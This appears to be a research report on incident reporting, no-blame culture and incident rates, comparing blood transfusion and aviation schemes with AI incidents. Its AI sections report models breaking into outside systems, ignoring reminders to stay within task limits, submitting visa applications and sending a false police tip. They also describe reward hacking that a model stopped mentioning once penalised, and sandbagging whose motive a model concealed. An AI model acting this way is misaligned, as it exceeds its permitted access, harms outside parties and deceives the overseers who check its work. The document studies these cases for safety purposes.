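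Anthropic used this method on the incidents involving unauthorised access. In one set of replays, Claude Mythos 5 never stopped on its own. It stopped in 90% of replays when researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the limits of the task immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The model followed the instruction but soon returned to what it had been doing. A missing instruction is therefore a less satisfactory explanation, because even a clear one lost much of its effect within a few steps.

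Replays can also test the recovery side of a tree. Another model broke into other companies' systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. The recovery was probably lucky, though it looked like good judgment. When Anthropic replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If each further block of ten actions offered the same independent chance, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might have carried on indefinitely.

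The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, but it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. A neutral insertion raised the rate to 14%, so part of the effect may have come from interrupting the model rather than from the statement.

The model's original target had shut down partway through the test, and the model had started looking elsewhere. In the replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. In every replay, it then gave up within four turns of losing its target. When the replays started later, after the model had begun to wonder whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of them. Part of the cause was therefore that the task gave the model no permitted way to stop, which a developer can correct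 without knowing what happened in training.

The visa case may have had a similar cause, since the model's practice form had also failed. Anthropic could test this by replaying the moment with a harmless copy of the government website. In some replays, the model would be instructed to stop and report a broken form. In others, a notice would make it obvious that the site was real. If only the instruction changed the model's behaviour, the model probably did not act as it did because it failed to recognise the site as real.

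The method has several weaknesses. An edited record is never quite the same as the original situation, and in longer replays another Claude model had to invent the responses from the outside world. A replay that starts halfway through includes everything the model has already done, so if the model continues to misbehave, the cause may lie earlier in the record. Anthropic relied on AI models to judge most of the results because there were too many for people to check. It trusts comparisons between versions of a replay more than any single percentage.

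Recreating the whole situation from the start avoids the problem of earlier actions, but the model may recognize that the situation is simulated. When Anthropic did this with two newer models, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This makes it hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

A replay also requires the exact version of the model, its settings and a full record of its inputs. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep this material and, when an incident is severe enough, to give investigators secure access to the model. Otherwise only the developer can run the experiment, and outsiders have to accept its choice of which causes to test.

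## Reporting without blame

The person who made a mistake often knows more about it than anyone else and has the most to lose by reporting it. A doctor who labelled a blood sample away from the patient's bedside could explain why, but may stay silent if explaining could end their career. Reporting schemes therefore offer some protection, usually called "no blame". That phrase covers four different promises, and a scheme can make one without the others.

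### Four promises in one phrase

When reporting is anonymous, not even the people who run the scheme know who sent the report, whereas when it is confidential, they know but do not tell anyone else. Immunity from discipline means an employer or licensing authority will not punish the people involved. Immunity from legal liability means neither a prosecutor nor an injured patient can win a court case over the mistake.

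*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how an American scheme combined these promises. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for pilots and punishes those who break them. In 1975, after a crash in Virginia killed 92 people, it set up a reporting programme but got few reports. Pilots' organisations distrusted the programme because they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. In 1976 the FAA handed the job of receiving reports to the space agency NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots.

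NASA asked reporters to put their names on the form so that analysts could call them with questions. About 16% of reports required a call back, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. The analysts then removed the strip with the name, ideally within 72 hours, and returned it to the reporter as a receipt. The FAA waived discipline if the report reached NASA within five days of the incident. The waiver covered everyone involved, so a pilot could describe a colleague's mistake without getting the colleague disciplined. It did not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passed those reports on with the name attached. The FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct if it had evidence from another source.

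People who report to SHOT get confidentiality and little else:

| Protection | US aviation scheme, 1976 | SHOT |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Only after analysts had removed the name | No, because SHOT may need to ask the hospital for details |
| Confidentiality | Yes, except for accidents and crimes | Yes, and its publications leave out the names of hospitals and patients |
| Immunity from discipline | Yes, with exceptions, if the report was on time | No, this is up to the employer |
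| Immunity from legal liability | No | No |

SHOT cannot promise more because it has no authority over employers, professional regulators or courts. A report to SHOT also does not replace the hospital's legal duties. Milser and Watt point out that the Blood Safety and Quality Regulations require an investigation of any event reportable to the MHRA. Whether a British nurse gets into trouble for an honest mistake therefore depends mostly on the hospital.

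### Where just culture draws the line

Many hospitals try to follow a principle called just culture, under which managers punish reckless or deliberate acts but not honest mistakes. A literal no-blame rule would forbid punishing either. AHRQ's *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results*, a webinar from the US agency for healthcare quality, describes just culture as an atmosphere of trust in which staff are encouraged to supply safety information, and even rewarded for it, but know which behaviour is unacceptable.

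One of SHOT's 2024 cases falls on the protected side. An intensive care unit had few handheld scanners, and the scanners on its mobile workstations did not reach the patients' wristbands, so nurses routinely printed spare wristbands and kept them at the desk. One nurse who was about to give platelets scanned a spare band that belonged to another patient, and the computer raised an alarm. The nurse had knowingly departed from the procedure, but so had everyone else on the unit, because the equipment made the proper check impractical. The hospital responded by reviewing its equipment. If it had punished the nurse, staff would have learned to hide the spare wristbands, and the scanners would still not have reached the patients.

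Suppose a nurse on the same unit sees another patient's name on a bag of blood, gives it anyway to save a walk to the refrigerator, and records that the names matched. A shortage of scanners does not explain that decision or the false record. A hospital with a just culture would discipline this nurse even if the patient was unharmed, because the nurse ignored an obvious danger and lied in the record.

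SHOT also tries to make investigations sound less accusatory. Milser and Watt suggest calling an investigation a "learning review", and replacing "pump user error by nurse" with "pump allowed incorrect programming". The second change removes blame but also omits the fact that somebody entered the wrong setting. "The nurse entered the wrong rate and the pump accepted it" would be just as neutral and more useful.

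If only the reporter is protected, people can still use reports to accuse each other. PSQH's *Avoid Punitive Approach to Your Safety Event Reporting* describes a study that classed 25% of a set of safety reports as punitive. Of these, 38% focused on an employee's behaviour, compared with 2% of the non-punitive reports. The aviation waiver dealt with this problem by covering everyone involved in the incident.

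### Whether protection brings in more reports

Healthcare staff often give fear as a reason for not reporting. *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, a survey of 308 nurses in 15 Jordanian hospitals, found that the main barriers included worry about disciplinary action, fear of blame and forgetting. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* identified punitive workplaces as a major deterrent and found that heavy workloads and a lack of feedback also discouraged staff.

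Surveys cannot show how many more reports a hospital would get if staff were not afraid to report. They also tend to group remedies together. In a survey of Australian anaesthetists cited in *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, 75% agreed that reporting would improve with measures that included legal protection and anonymity, but also feedback, role models and clear guidelines.

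*Improved incident reporting* followed a large emergency department for 30 months while it introduced a standard way for colleagues to review incidents. The reviews were non-punitive but not anonymous. Staff submitted 314 reports over the whole period, about ten a month, and reported more often after the change.

Reports increased much more at Children's National, an American hospital system. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Children's National Health System is doubling safety event reports*, the annual number rose from 4,668 to 10,971 in three years, while anonymous reporting fell by 69%. Staff seem to have become more willing to give their names, which would be odd if they feared punishment. But there was no comparison hospital. The median time to submit a report also fell by about 30%, so reporting may have become easier as well as safer.

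When an organisation changes how it counts reports, the number of reports people send can appear to change. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, gives an example from the FAA's separate database of near collisions. After the government fired three quarters of its air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA cited a falling number of reported near collisions as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group then found that many reports had never reached the database. The FAA changed its procedures in January 1985 and raised its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589.

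Pilots reported 758 near collisions in 1985, about 150% more than the original figure for 1984 but only 29% more than the corrected one. If the FAA had introduced a new promise of immunity in January 1985, someone doing a simple before-and-after study would have attributed the effect of better filing to the promise.

Stronger studies are scarce. *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care* (Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues, 2022) found only four that met its standards. One compared hospitals with and without a new reporting system and found a significant improvement. The other three tracked reporting over time, and only one found a significant rise, which began after nine months. The review concluded that the evidence was too limited to guide practice. All four studies tested new reporting systems in general, so even clearer results would not have isolated the effect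 of protecting people who report.

When the aviation scheme moved to NASA, several things changed at once, including who received the reports. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of immunity, though the scheme is often cited as proof that immunity works. When asked for a 1979 evaluation whether the scheme had made flying safer, pilots' groups and others in aviation identified significant benefits, while the FAA's responses were largely negative. Pilots and the FAA both had an interest in the answer, since immunity protected pilots and took away some of the FAA's power to punish.

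Staff consistently say that fear of punishment stops them from reporting, and they are probably right. It is unknown how much a formal promise not to punish staff who report helps. A trusted recipient, a short form and a reply to the reporter may matter just as much.

### What patients and courts are owed

Since 2014, NHS organisations in England have had a legal duty of candour. If an incident has caused a patient significant harm, or still could, the organisation must tell the patient, apologise and follow up in writing. The duty does not normally cover errors that staff catch before the transfusion. An organisation can tell the patient what happened and still report the error confidentially, because transfusion staff elsewhere need only the lesson from it.

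Criminal law is harder to reconcile with just culture. In May 2014, a nurse at a London heart hospital gave AB blood to a 76-year-old group O patient who had just had a successful bypass operation. HuffPost UK's *Nurse Found Guilty Of Unlawful Killing After Giving Patient Wrong Blood Type* reports that she had taken the wrong blood from a dispenser resembling a vending machine. The patient died the next evening. In December 2016, a court found her guilty of unlawful killing by gross negligence. The Comet, a local newspaper, reported a sentence of 18 months in prison, suspended for two years, and 200 hours of community service.

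The nurse had also tried to blame a colleague, according to HuffPost UK's *Nurse To Be Sentenced For Unlawful Killing*. A just culture would not protect that, because it was deliberate. But the conviction was for her mistakes and the death they caused. If the patient had been group AB, the same mistakes would probably have done no harm, and nobody could have charged her with this offence, which requires a death. Just culture means judging the conduct regardless of the result.

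Prosecutors can also charge the employer. *R v Benjamin Aninakwa and NE London NHS Foundation Trust* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), a case unrelated to transfusion, records that a ward manager stood trial for gross negligence manslaughter alongside his NHS trust, which was charged with corporate manslaughter. Both also faced alternative charges under health and safety law. Such prosecutions are very rare compared with the thousands of error reports SHOT receives each year, but their rarity may not reassure a frightened nurse, and no reporting scheme can truthfully promise that a fatal error will not lead to a court case.

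### Employees of AI companies

In AI, the reporter might be an employee, the company, a user or even the model. An employee may report the employer's misconduct, such as a decision to ignore a dangerous test result, or their own mistake, such as leaving a test connected to the internet. Whistleblower laws deal with reports of employer misconduct.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers at frontier AI developers, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees a channel for anonymous internal reports and keep the reporter informed about their response. Other staff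 must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

In the European Union, the whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. Whoever receives the report must keep the reporter's identity confidential, the employer may not retaliate, and the reporter is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if that was necessary to reveal the breach. These are three of the four protections, but they cover only the act of reporting, so whistleblowers who took part in the misconduct can still face punishment for it.

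In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended clear whistleblower protections. They argued that such protections bring out information that developers do not disclose themselves. California enacted SB 53 three months after the report.

Neither law does much to protect people who report near misses. Suppose an engineer notices that an agent tried to leave its test environment and the last barrier stopped it. The incident may not break any law, and the danger may be far below California's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The engineer might have no clear protection for reporting it outside the company.

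The laws give even less protection to an engineer who caused the problem. Anthropic traced its models' break-ins to a configuration error in the tests, which somebody presumably made. If a company fires people for such mistakes, the next engineer who makes one is likely to correct the setting without telling anyone that a model had been on the open internet for a week. To prevent this, AI companies would need a just culture, as hospitals do.

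### Safe harbours for companies

A safe harbour is a rule that protects those who meet certain conditions from some legal consequences. Companies want one for incident reports because the reports can be used against them. A candid report may reveal what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers will therefore want the report to be short and vague.

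Proposals differ in which of the four protections they include. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, argued in 2023 that AI should copy aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting of near misses. GovAI wants to pilot safe harbours, and IAPS suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

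Aviation law also shows that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites a 2014 EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with just culture and requires authorities to remove identifying details. The paper suggests that a similar approach could support Article 73 of the AI Act. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that aviation separates the airlines, the regulators and the accident investigators. It warns that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

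The main objection is that a safe harbour could shield companies from claims by people they have harmed. A person injured by an AI system usually has to prove what went wrong inside it, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. If filing a report made the company immune, it could avoid compensating the victim.

The aviation precedent does not support protection that broad. The American scheme protected individuals from discipline by the FAA and excluded accidents, so it gave airlines no defence against claims by injured passengers. Even so, the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed in 1979 to abolish what he called "blanket immunity" because it hampered enforcement. The aviation industry protested, and he settled for a compromise.

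The objection is weak for near misses. If an agent tries to delete a customer's records and fails, the customer has lost nothing, so a promise not to fine the company takes nothing from a victim. The public loses some deterrence but gains information it probably would not have had otherwise. Shrishak also had this kind of case in mind.

If an incident has done harm, lawmakers could bar the victim from using the company's report as evidence in court, but still let the victim demand the underlying logs, question witnesses and sue. To make sure victims knew about the incident, the company would have to notify the people affected, much as the duty of candour requires of hospitals. Such a rule would make candour less risky for companies, though they would still worry that a detailed report might help a plaintiff find other evidence.

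Another difficulty is deciding when the time limit for reporting should start. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. A five-day limit starting from the incident, as in the aviation scheme, would have denied Anthropic any protection and given it less reason to come forward. A limit starting from discovery would have rewarded prompt disclosure but not prompt detection. A safe harbour could start the limit at discovery and also require adequate monitoring, so that a company could not benefit from failing to look for incidents.

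Confidentiality is harder to provide in frontier AI than in aviation because there are so few frontier developers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative text with categories broad enough that each contains a good number of reports, but with so few developers the categories might have to be so broad that other companies could learn very little from them. A government may therefore find it easier to promise an AI developer immunity from fines than confidentiality.

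### Users and outside testers

Wei and Heim include users and victims among the people who should be able to report AI incidents. Most users have done nothing that anyone would punish, so they need immunity less than employees do. Their main concern is probably privacy, because a useful report may have to include a conversation about their health, work or family. A scheme could accept the conversation confidentially and publish only a summary.

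Some users have reason to fear reporting. A doctor who copied a wrong dose from an AI tool is in much the same position as a nurse who skipped a check, and an office worker may have caused an incident with a tool the employer had banned. If employers discipline people who report, developers may never hear about the faults. A just culture in AI would have to include the organisations that use models as well as those that build them.

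People who look for faults face another risk, because testing a model's safeguards can break the developer's terms of use. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend a safe harbour for third-party evaluators. Unlike the safe harbours for companies, this would protect the people who reveal a failure.

### A penalty that made a model say less

AI developers face a similar problem when they train a model. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a task, grades the result and adjusts the model so that results that earn high grades become more likely. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that recognises the test questions and returns stored answers. The shortcut often appears in the model's written reasoning, so developers can check that reasoning for signs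 of cheating.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
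| Words about reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the 26% fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while the number it did mention fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop is a count of words, so it overstates the fall in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to.

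Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from a small run, not part of any production model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Google cites the result to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

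If a hospital punished nurses for each error they reported, its records would probably show much the same pattern, with fewer reports and no fewer errors. Nurses would decide to keep quiet after hearing about a colleague's punishment, but the model need not have decided anything or understood that there was a penalty. Training gave lower grades to reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, which made such reasoning less likely.

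### Training a model to confess

OpenAI tried the opposite approach in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After answering a user, the model is told to write a "confession" in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the grade for the answer, so a model that gets a good grade by cheating can still earn a good score for admitting it.

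Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in. They note that the comparison fails because a real informant would not usually keep the proceeds. Of the four protections, the model has complete immunity from discipline but no anonymity or confidentiality, since the developer knows which model confessed to what. The immunity is also wider than in a just culture, because it covers deliberate violations.

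The confession grader can make mistakes too, so the model might learn to lie to it. Barak and colleagues use an example to explain why they expect honesty to earn more reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the task grader. The trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also have a 50% chance of success. But the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick, so an honest confession may convince the confession grader more than half the time and earn more than the lie. The argument depends on a true confession being easier to support than a false one.

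One experiment tested this with a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the grader often accepted the labels. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

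OpenAI then tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all the tests, so the model must have failed to confess to a larger share of its violations. If it had broken instructions in 40% of the tests, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its violations.

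Most of the violations that confessions missed involved an instruction the model had misunderstood or a mistake it did not detect, so confessions cannot replace checks against independent records.

In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that the model more often stated plainly that it had broken an instruction, where it had previously said it was unsure. The results were worse in a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had read that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the limit, so an investigator would not have learned its motive.

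Confessions also cover only the questions on the form. Written reasoning can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about, and in many of the tests Barak and colleagues ran, a monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning. These tests were an imperfect match for confessions, as many measured whether a hint had influenced the model rather than whether the model had misbehaved. However, confessions also work for models that do not write out any reasoning.

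### How far a model resembles a member of staff

The Google and OpenAI results both support separating the system that collects admissions from the system that imposes penalties, as hospitals and aviation authorities do. The FAA assigned the collection of admissions to NASA, and OpenAI assigned it to a separate grader. A developer can be stricter than a hospital about not penalizing admissions, because it controls how every grade is calculated and no prosecutor can overrule it.

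Pilots had to believe the promise, which their earlier experience with the FAA made difficult, but the reward can change a model's behaviour even if the model does not trust its developer. The protection may also be weaker over a longer period than it first appears. If a developer uses confessions to find shortcuts and then penalises those shortcuts in the next round of training, the model is indirectly penalised for confessing. OpenAI's experiments were small and did not show whether models would remain honest under those conditions. A hospital has a similar problem if it never disciplines people who report but always sends them for retraining.

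Just culture is also meant to be fair to staff, who should not lose their jobs over mistakes that anyone might have made. The case for confessions rests only on getting accurate information, not on fairness to the model. If punishing confessions made models more honest, OpenAI would have no reason to avoid it, but a hospital would still have fairness as a reason not to punish staff who report such mistakes.

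Neither experiment compared a protected confession with a punished one. A developer could do this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and letting a confession lower the answer's grade for only one copy. Graders who knew which answers broke the rules could then count how many violations each copy admitted. Hospitals have never been able to run such a well-controlled test on their staff. Even a clear result would apply only to models that had not learned to deceive their graders deliberately.

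## Counting incidents against use

A hospital that stops punishing staff for honest mistakes will probably get more reports, and an outsider who sees only the total may conclude that the hospital has become more dangerous. To judge whether it has, the outsider needs to know how much blood the hospital used and what share of incidents its staff reported.

### What a reported rate measures

Suppose that N incidents happen in a year and that people report a share s of them. If U is the amount of use, such as the number of blood components issued, then:

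reported rate = (N × s) ÷ U = true rate × s

If the reported rate doubles, incidents may have become twice as common, people may be reporting twice the share of them, or both may have risen by a smaller amount.

SHOT received 1.09 reports per 1,000 components issued in 2010 and 2.38 in 2025, according to Poles (2026), in *Participation in United Kingdom (UK) Haemovigilance*. Reports grew by 61%, from 3,200 to 5,147, while components issued fell by about 26%. The fall in components alone would have raised the rate by about a third.

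Better reporting could explain the whole increase only if hospitals reported less than 46% of their incidents in 2010 (1.09 ÷ 2.38), since they cannot report more than 100%. That is quite possible. SHOT has also widened the range of incidents it accepts, which raises the reported rate without any change in safety.

The rate also depends on which reports SHOT counts. It received 5,147 in 2025. It withdrew 863 of these, including mild reactions and events found to be unrelated to transfusion, and another 538 were still incomplete at the end of the year. The 4,046 reports it analysed, some from earlier years, give a rate of 1.87 per 1,000.

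Differences between places are just as hard to interpret. SHOT's *Chapter 2 Participation in UK Haemovigilance 2025 supplementary information* gives 31.0 reports per 10,000 components for Scotland in 2025 and 18.7 for Northern Ireland. In Wales the rate rose from 19.7 to 28.6 in one year. A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that Welsh hospitals made 45% more mistakes.

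Poles advises hospitals to compare their rates with those of similarly sized hospitals that treat similar patients. A low rate may mean that the safeguards work, or that incidents recorded on the hospital's own system never reach the transfusion team. A high rate may mean that the safeguards are weak, or that staff are reporting mild reactions that SHOT does not collect.

### How much goes unreported

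To estimate what share of cases staff report, researchers must find cases another way. One way is to test platelets for bacteria when the hospital issues them, then check what happened to patients who received contaminated units. *Bacterial Contamination of Platelet Products* describes an analysis of this kind that found 22 septic reactions. Caregivers recognised 18 of them but reported only eight to the transfusion service.

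Most of the missing reports were therefore for reactions that staff had recognised. Staff recognised 82% of the cases and reported 44% of those, or 36% of all cases. Training them to recognise septic reactions would have helped with only four of the 14 missing reports. On these figures, the true number of reactions was 2.75 times the reported number, but 22 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the reported share is about 17% to 59%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.8.

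Circulatory overload may be even easier to miss, because many of the patients are already short of breath. *Transfusion-associated circulatory overload after plasma transfusion* (2012) followed 84 patients who received 272 units of plasma in one month. It found four cases, or one for every 68 units, and staff had reported none of them. This is strong evidence of under-reporting, but four cases are too few to estimate its size reliably. Even if staff normally reported half of such cases, they would report none of four one time in 16.

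In *Incidence of transfusion reactions*, Hendrickson, Roubinian and colleagues used active surveillance and an expert panel at several American centres and found serious reactions in 1.1% of 4,857 transfusion episodes, or about one in 91. SHOT's reports imply serious harm for about one in every 13,500 components, a rate roughly 150 times lower. Under-reporting cannot explain the whole gap, because one episode can include several components, and the patients and the definitions of "serious" also differ.

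No single multiplier will correct a scheme's figures for underreporting, because staff report a larger share of some harms than of others. They are more likely to report a death from mismatched blood than breathlessness caused by circulatory overload in a patient with a weak heart. A ranking of harms by number of reports will therefore place circulatory overload too low.

### What "1 in 40,000" includes

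Narayan and colleagues put the risk of death from transfusion in the UK in 2025 at about 1 in 40,000 components issued, and the risk of serious but non-fatal harm at about 1 in 13,500, based on 160 cases. Of those cases, 83 were fevers, allergic reactions or drops in blood pressure.

The first figure includes every death that SHOT considered at least possibly related to transfusion. Other choices give very different risks from the same 2,164,678 components:

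| Deaths included | Number | Risk per component issued |
|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 54 | 1 in 40,000 |
| All except deaths involving delays | 36 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Certain or probable | 16 | 1 in 135,000 |
| Certain only | 1 | 1 in 2.2 million |

Dividing by the number of components issued works poorly for delays. Fifteen of the deaths involved late transfusions, and three involved late doses of prothrombin complex concentrate, a clotting medicine that the component total does not include. Because the danger in these cases came from treatment the patient did not get in time, the number of urgent requests would be a better denominator.

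A patient's risk also differs from the 1 in 40,000 because patients often need more than one component. If every unit carried the same risk, a patient who received four would face a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The actual risk depends heavily on how ill the patient is. Hospitals also discard some of the units issued to them, so the risk per unit transfused is slightly higher than the risk per unit issued.

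### Samples or components

The best denominator for an error is the number of times that error could have happened. For wrong blood in tube, that is the number of samples taken. This differs from the number of patients transfused, because many patients give a sample but never need blood, and some give several samples.

In the National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion, the number of such errors that hospitals found per month almost tripled between the 2012 and 2022 audits. But the number of samples per month also grew, from about 282,000 to 529,000, so the error rate rose by roughly half, from about 1 in 8,500 samples to 1 in 5,700. Chance alone would rarely produce an increase that large, though better detection might.

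If the audit had divided errors by components, the growth in sampling would have looked like growing carelessness. Errors per component would have risen by 88% even if blood use and the error rate per sample had stayed the same.

SHOT received a record 992 reports for 2025 of samples labelled with the wrong patient's name, but it publishes no count of samples taken. Dividing the reports by blood components gives a rate of about 1 in 2,200. Dividing by samples gives about 1 in 6,400, if hospitals took samples at the 2022 rate all year. Only the second figure is an estimate of how often samples are mislabelled, and the true rate is higher because staff miss some errors and do not report others.

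Incident counts without denominators also cannot show which methods or staff are safest. Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy knew how the sample was labelled in 932 of the 992 cases. Staff wrote 804 of those labels by hand and produced 128 (14%) electronically. If staff label 14% of all samples electronically, the two methods are equally risky. If they label 5% electronically, electronic labelling is about three times as risky as handwriting, and if they label 30%, it is a little over a third as risky.

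The audit had the same problem with staff groups. Nurses had taken 3,784 of the samples that laboratories rejected for labelling errors, doctors 2,976 and midwives 2,505. Nobody knew how many samples each group had taken in total, so the audit did not compare their error rates.

### Five cases in a year

Rates for rare events are also weak evidence because a few cases more or less can change them dramatically. Hospitals reported five ABO-incompatible red cell transfusions in 2025. If such cases occur independently and the underlying risk stays the same, the Poisson distribution gives a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 11.7 for the true average number of cases a year.

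The annual counts from 2015 to 2025 were 7, 3, 1, 4, 4, 7, 0, 5, 7, 1 and 5. The fivefold increase from 2024 to 2025 could be due to chance. If the risk was the same in both years, six cases would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time.

The year without any cases, 2021, is no better evidence of progress. Cases averaged four a year over the whole period, and at that rate the chance of at least one year without cases in eleven is about 18%. The whole series is compatible with a constant risk, which would produce at least this much variation by chance about one time in ten.

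A real improvement would also take a long time to detect. If a new safety measure halved the average from four cases a year to two, SHOT would need about eleven years of data before the change and eleven after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Near misses accumulate much faster, but most of them come from a different step in the process.

### Comparing France, the UK and Germany

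Ten years of data from three countries give larger numbers. America's Blood Centers' *ABO Incompatible Transfusion and Causes Explored* summarises a study of ABO-incompatible red cell transfusions from 2013 to 2022. The intervals in this table reflect only chance variation in the number of cases, and the last column leaves out patients who had no measurable reaction:

| Country | Cases | Rate per 100,000 units | 95% interval | Cases without a reaction | Rate with a reaction |
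|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 47 | 0.19 | 0.14–0.25 | 21% | 0.15 |
| UK | 50 | 0.28 | 0.21–0.37 | 40% | 0.17 |
| Germany | 253 | 0.71 | 0.63–0.80 | 17% | 0.59 |

The study describes the French and British rates as similar. The data are compatible with equal rates, but also with a British rate about twice the French one. A single year's data would be of little use for this comparison. In 2021 the UK had no cases, while France had at least two and Germany at least 14, so that year alone would have given the UK the lowest rate of the three.

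The share of patients who had no reaction to mismatched blood provides a rough check on reporting. The effect of a mismatch depends largely on the patient's antibodies and the amount of blood, so this share should not differ much between countries. It is about twice as high in the UK as in the other two countries, which suggests that British hospitals find or report more of the harmless cases. Counting only patients who had a reaction, the British and French rates are almost the same. But part of the difference could be medical, because the most common mismatch in all three countries, group A blood given to a group O patient, made up 72% of cases in France but only 50% in the UK.

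Germany's higher rate is too large to be chance. Under-reporting is unlikely to explain it either, because Germany had made reporting mandatory only a year before the study began and probably missed cases in the early years. *To err is human … so how can we prevent all ABO-incompatible transfusions?*, a commentary on the study, notes that the true gap may therefore be even wider. (The commentary also gives the British rate as 0.17, which is actually the standard deviation of the yearly rates.)

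It is harder to say what Germany does differently. Staff in both France and Germany test the patient's blood against the unit at the bedside, while British staff rely on an identity check. The commentary concludes that the bedside test may add little to safety. In France, staff did the test in 42 of the 47 cases but performed or read it wrongly in 41 of those. But a study of incompatible transfusions cannot include the times the test worked and staff sent the blood back. To measure the test's value, researchers would need to know how many mismatches reached the bedside in each country and how many the test stopped.

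Comparisons of all transfusion reactions can be even more misleading, because countries collect different data. *Blood Transfusion Reactions—A Comprehensive Review of the Literature including a Swiss Perspective* puts the number of reports in 2020 at 0.74% of blood products transfused in Switzerland, 0.32% in France and 0.02% in Germany. The German figure covers only suspected serious reactions. France's 610 severe reactions also come to 0.02% of its products, so the gap between France and Germany disappears when only serious cases are compared.

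### AI incidents without a count of use

Public databases of AI incidents have no denominator. The number of entries can grow because more people use AI, because journalists take more interest or because the systems have become more dangerous. The databases' own methods can also affect the number. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage them to submit more. If entries doubled while use tripled and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, the rate of incidents would have fallen by a third.

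The numerator is unsettled too. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model when that harm is spread across many people. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted, one in May and 19 in August, could be one incident, two or 20. A count of 20 is reasonable for measuring the burden on the State Department, but using it in a Poisson interval would be a mistake because the August applications probably had a common cause and were not independent events.

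Anthropic's searches for break-ins by its models show how much the choice of denominator can change a rate. Anthropic found three incidents in its first scan, or one in 47,000 transcripts, and four in a later, much larger search, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the count is higher.

The two rates measure different things, and neither measures well how dangerous the models are when they can do this kind of harm. In most of the 481 million transcripts in the later search, the model presumably had no opportunity to break into anything. Dividing by the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access gives about one in 2.3 million, but some of those signs may be just a web address in the text. The closest equivalent to a blood sample would be a hacking test in which the model had access to the real internet.

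### Choosing a unit for AI agents

Developers could divide the number of incidents by the number of requests to the model, conversations, tasks, hours of work, or actions that could do serious harm, such as sending money or deleting data. The choice of denominator matters most when a new version works differently from the old one.

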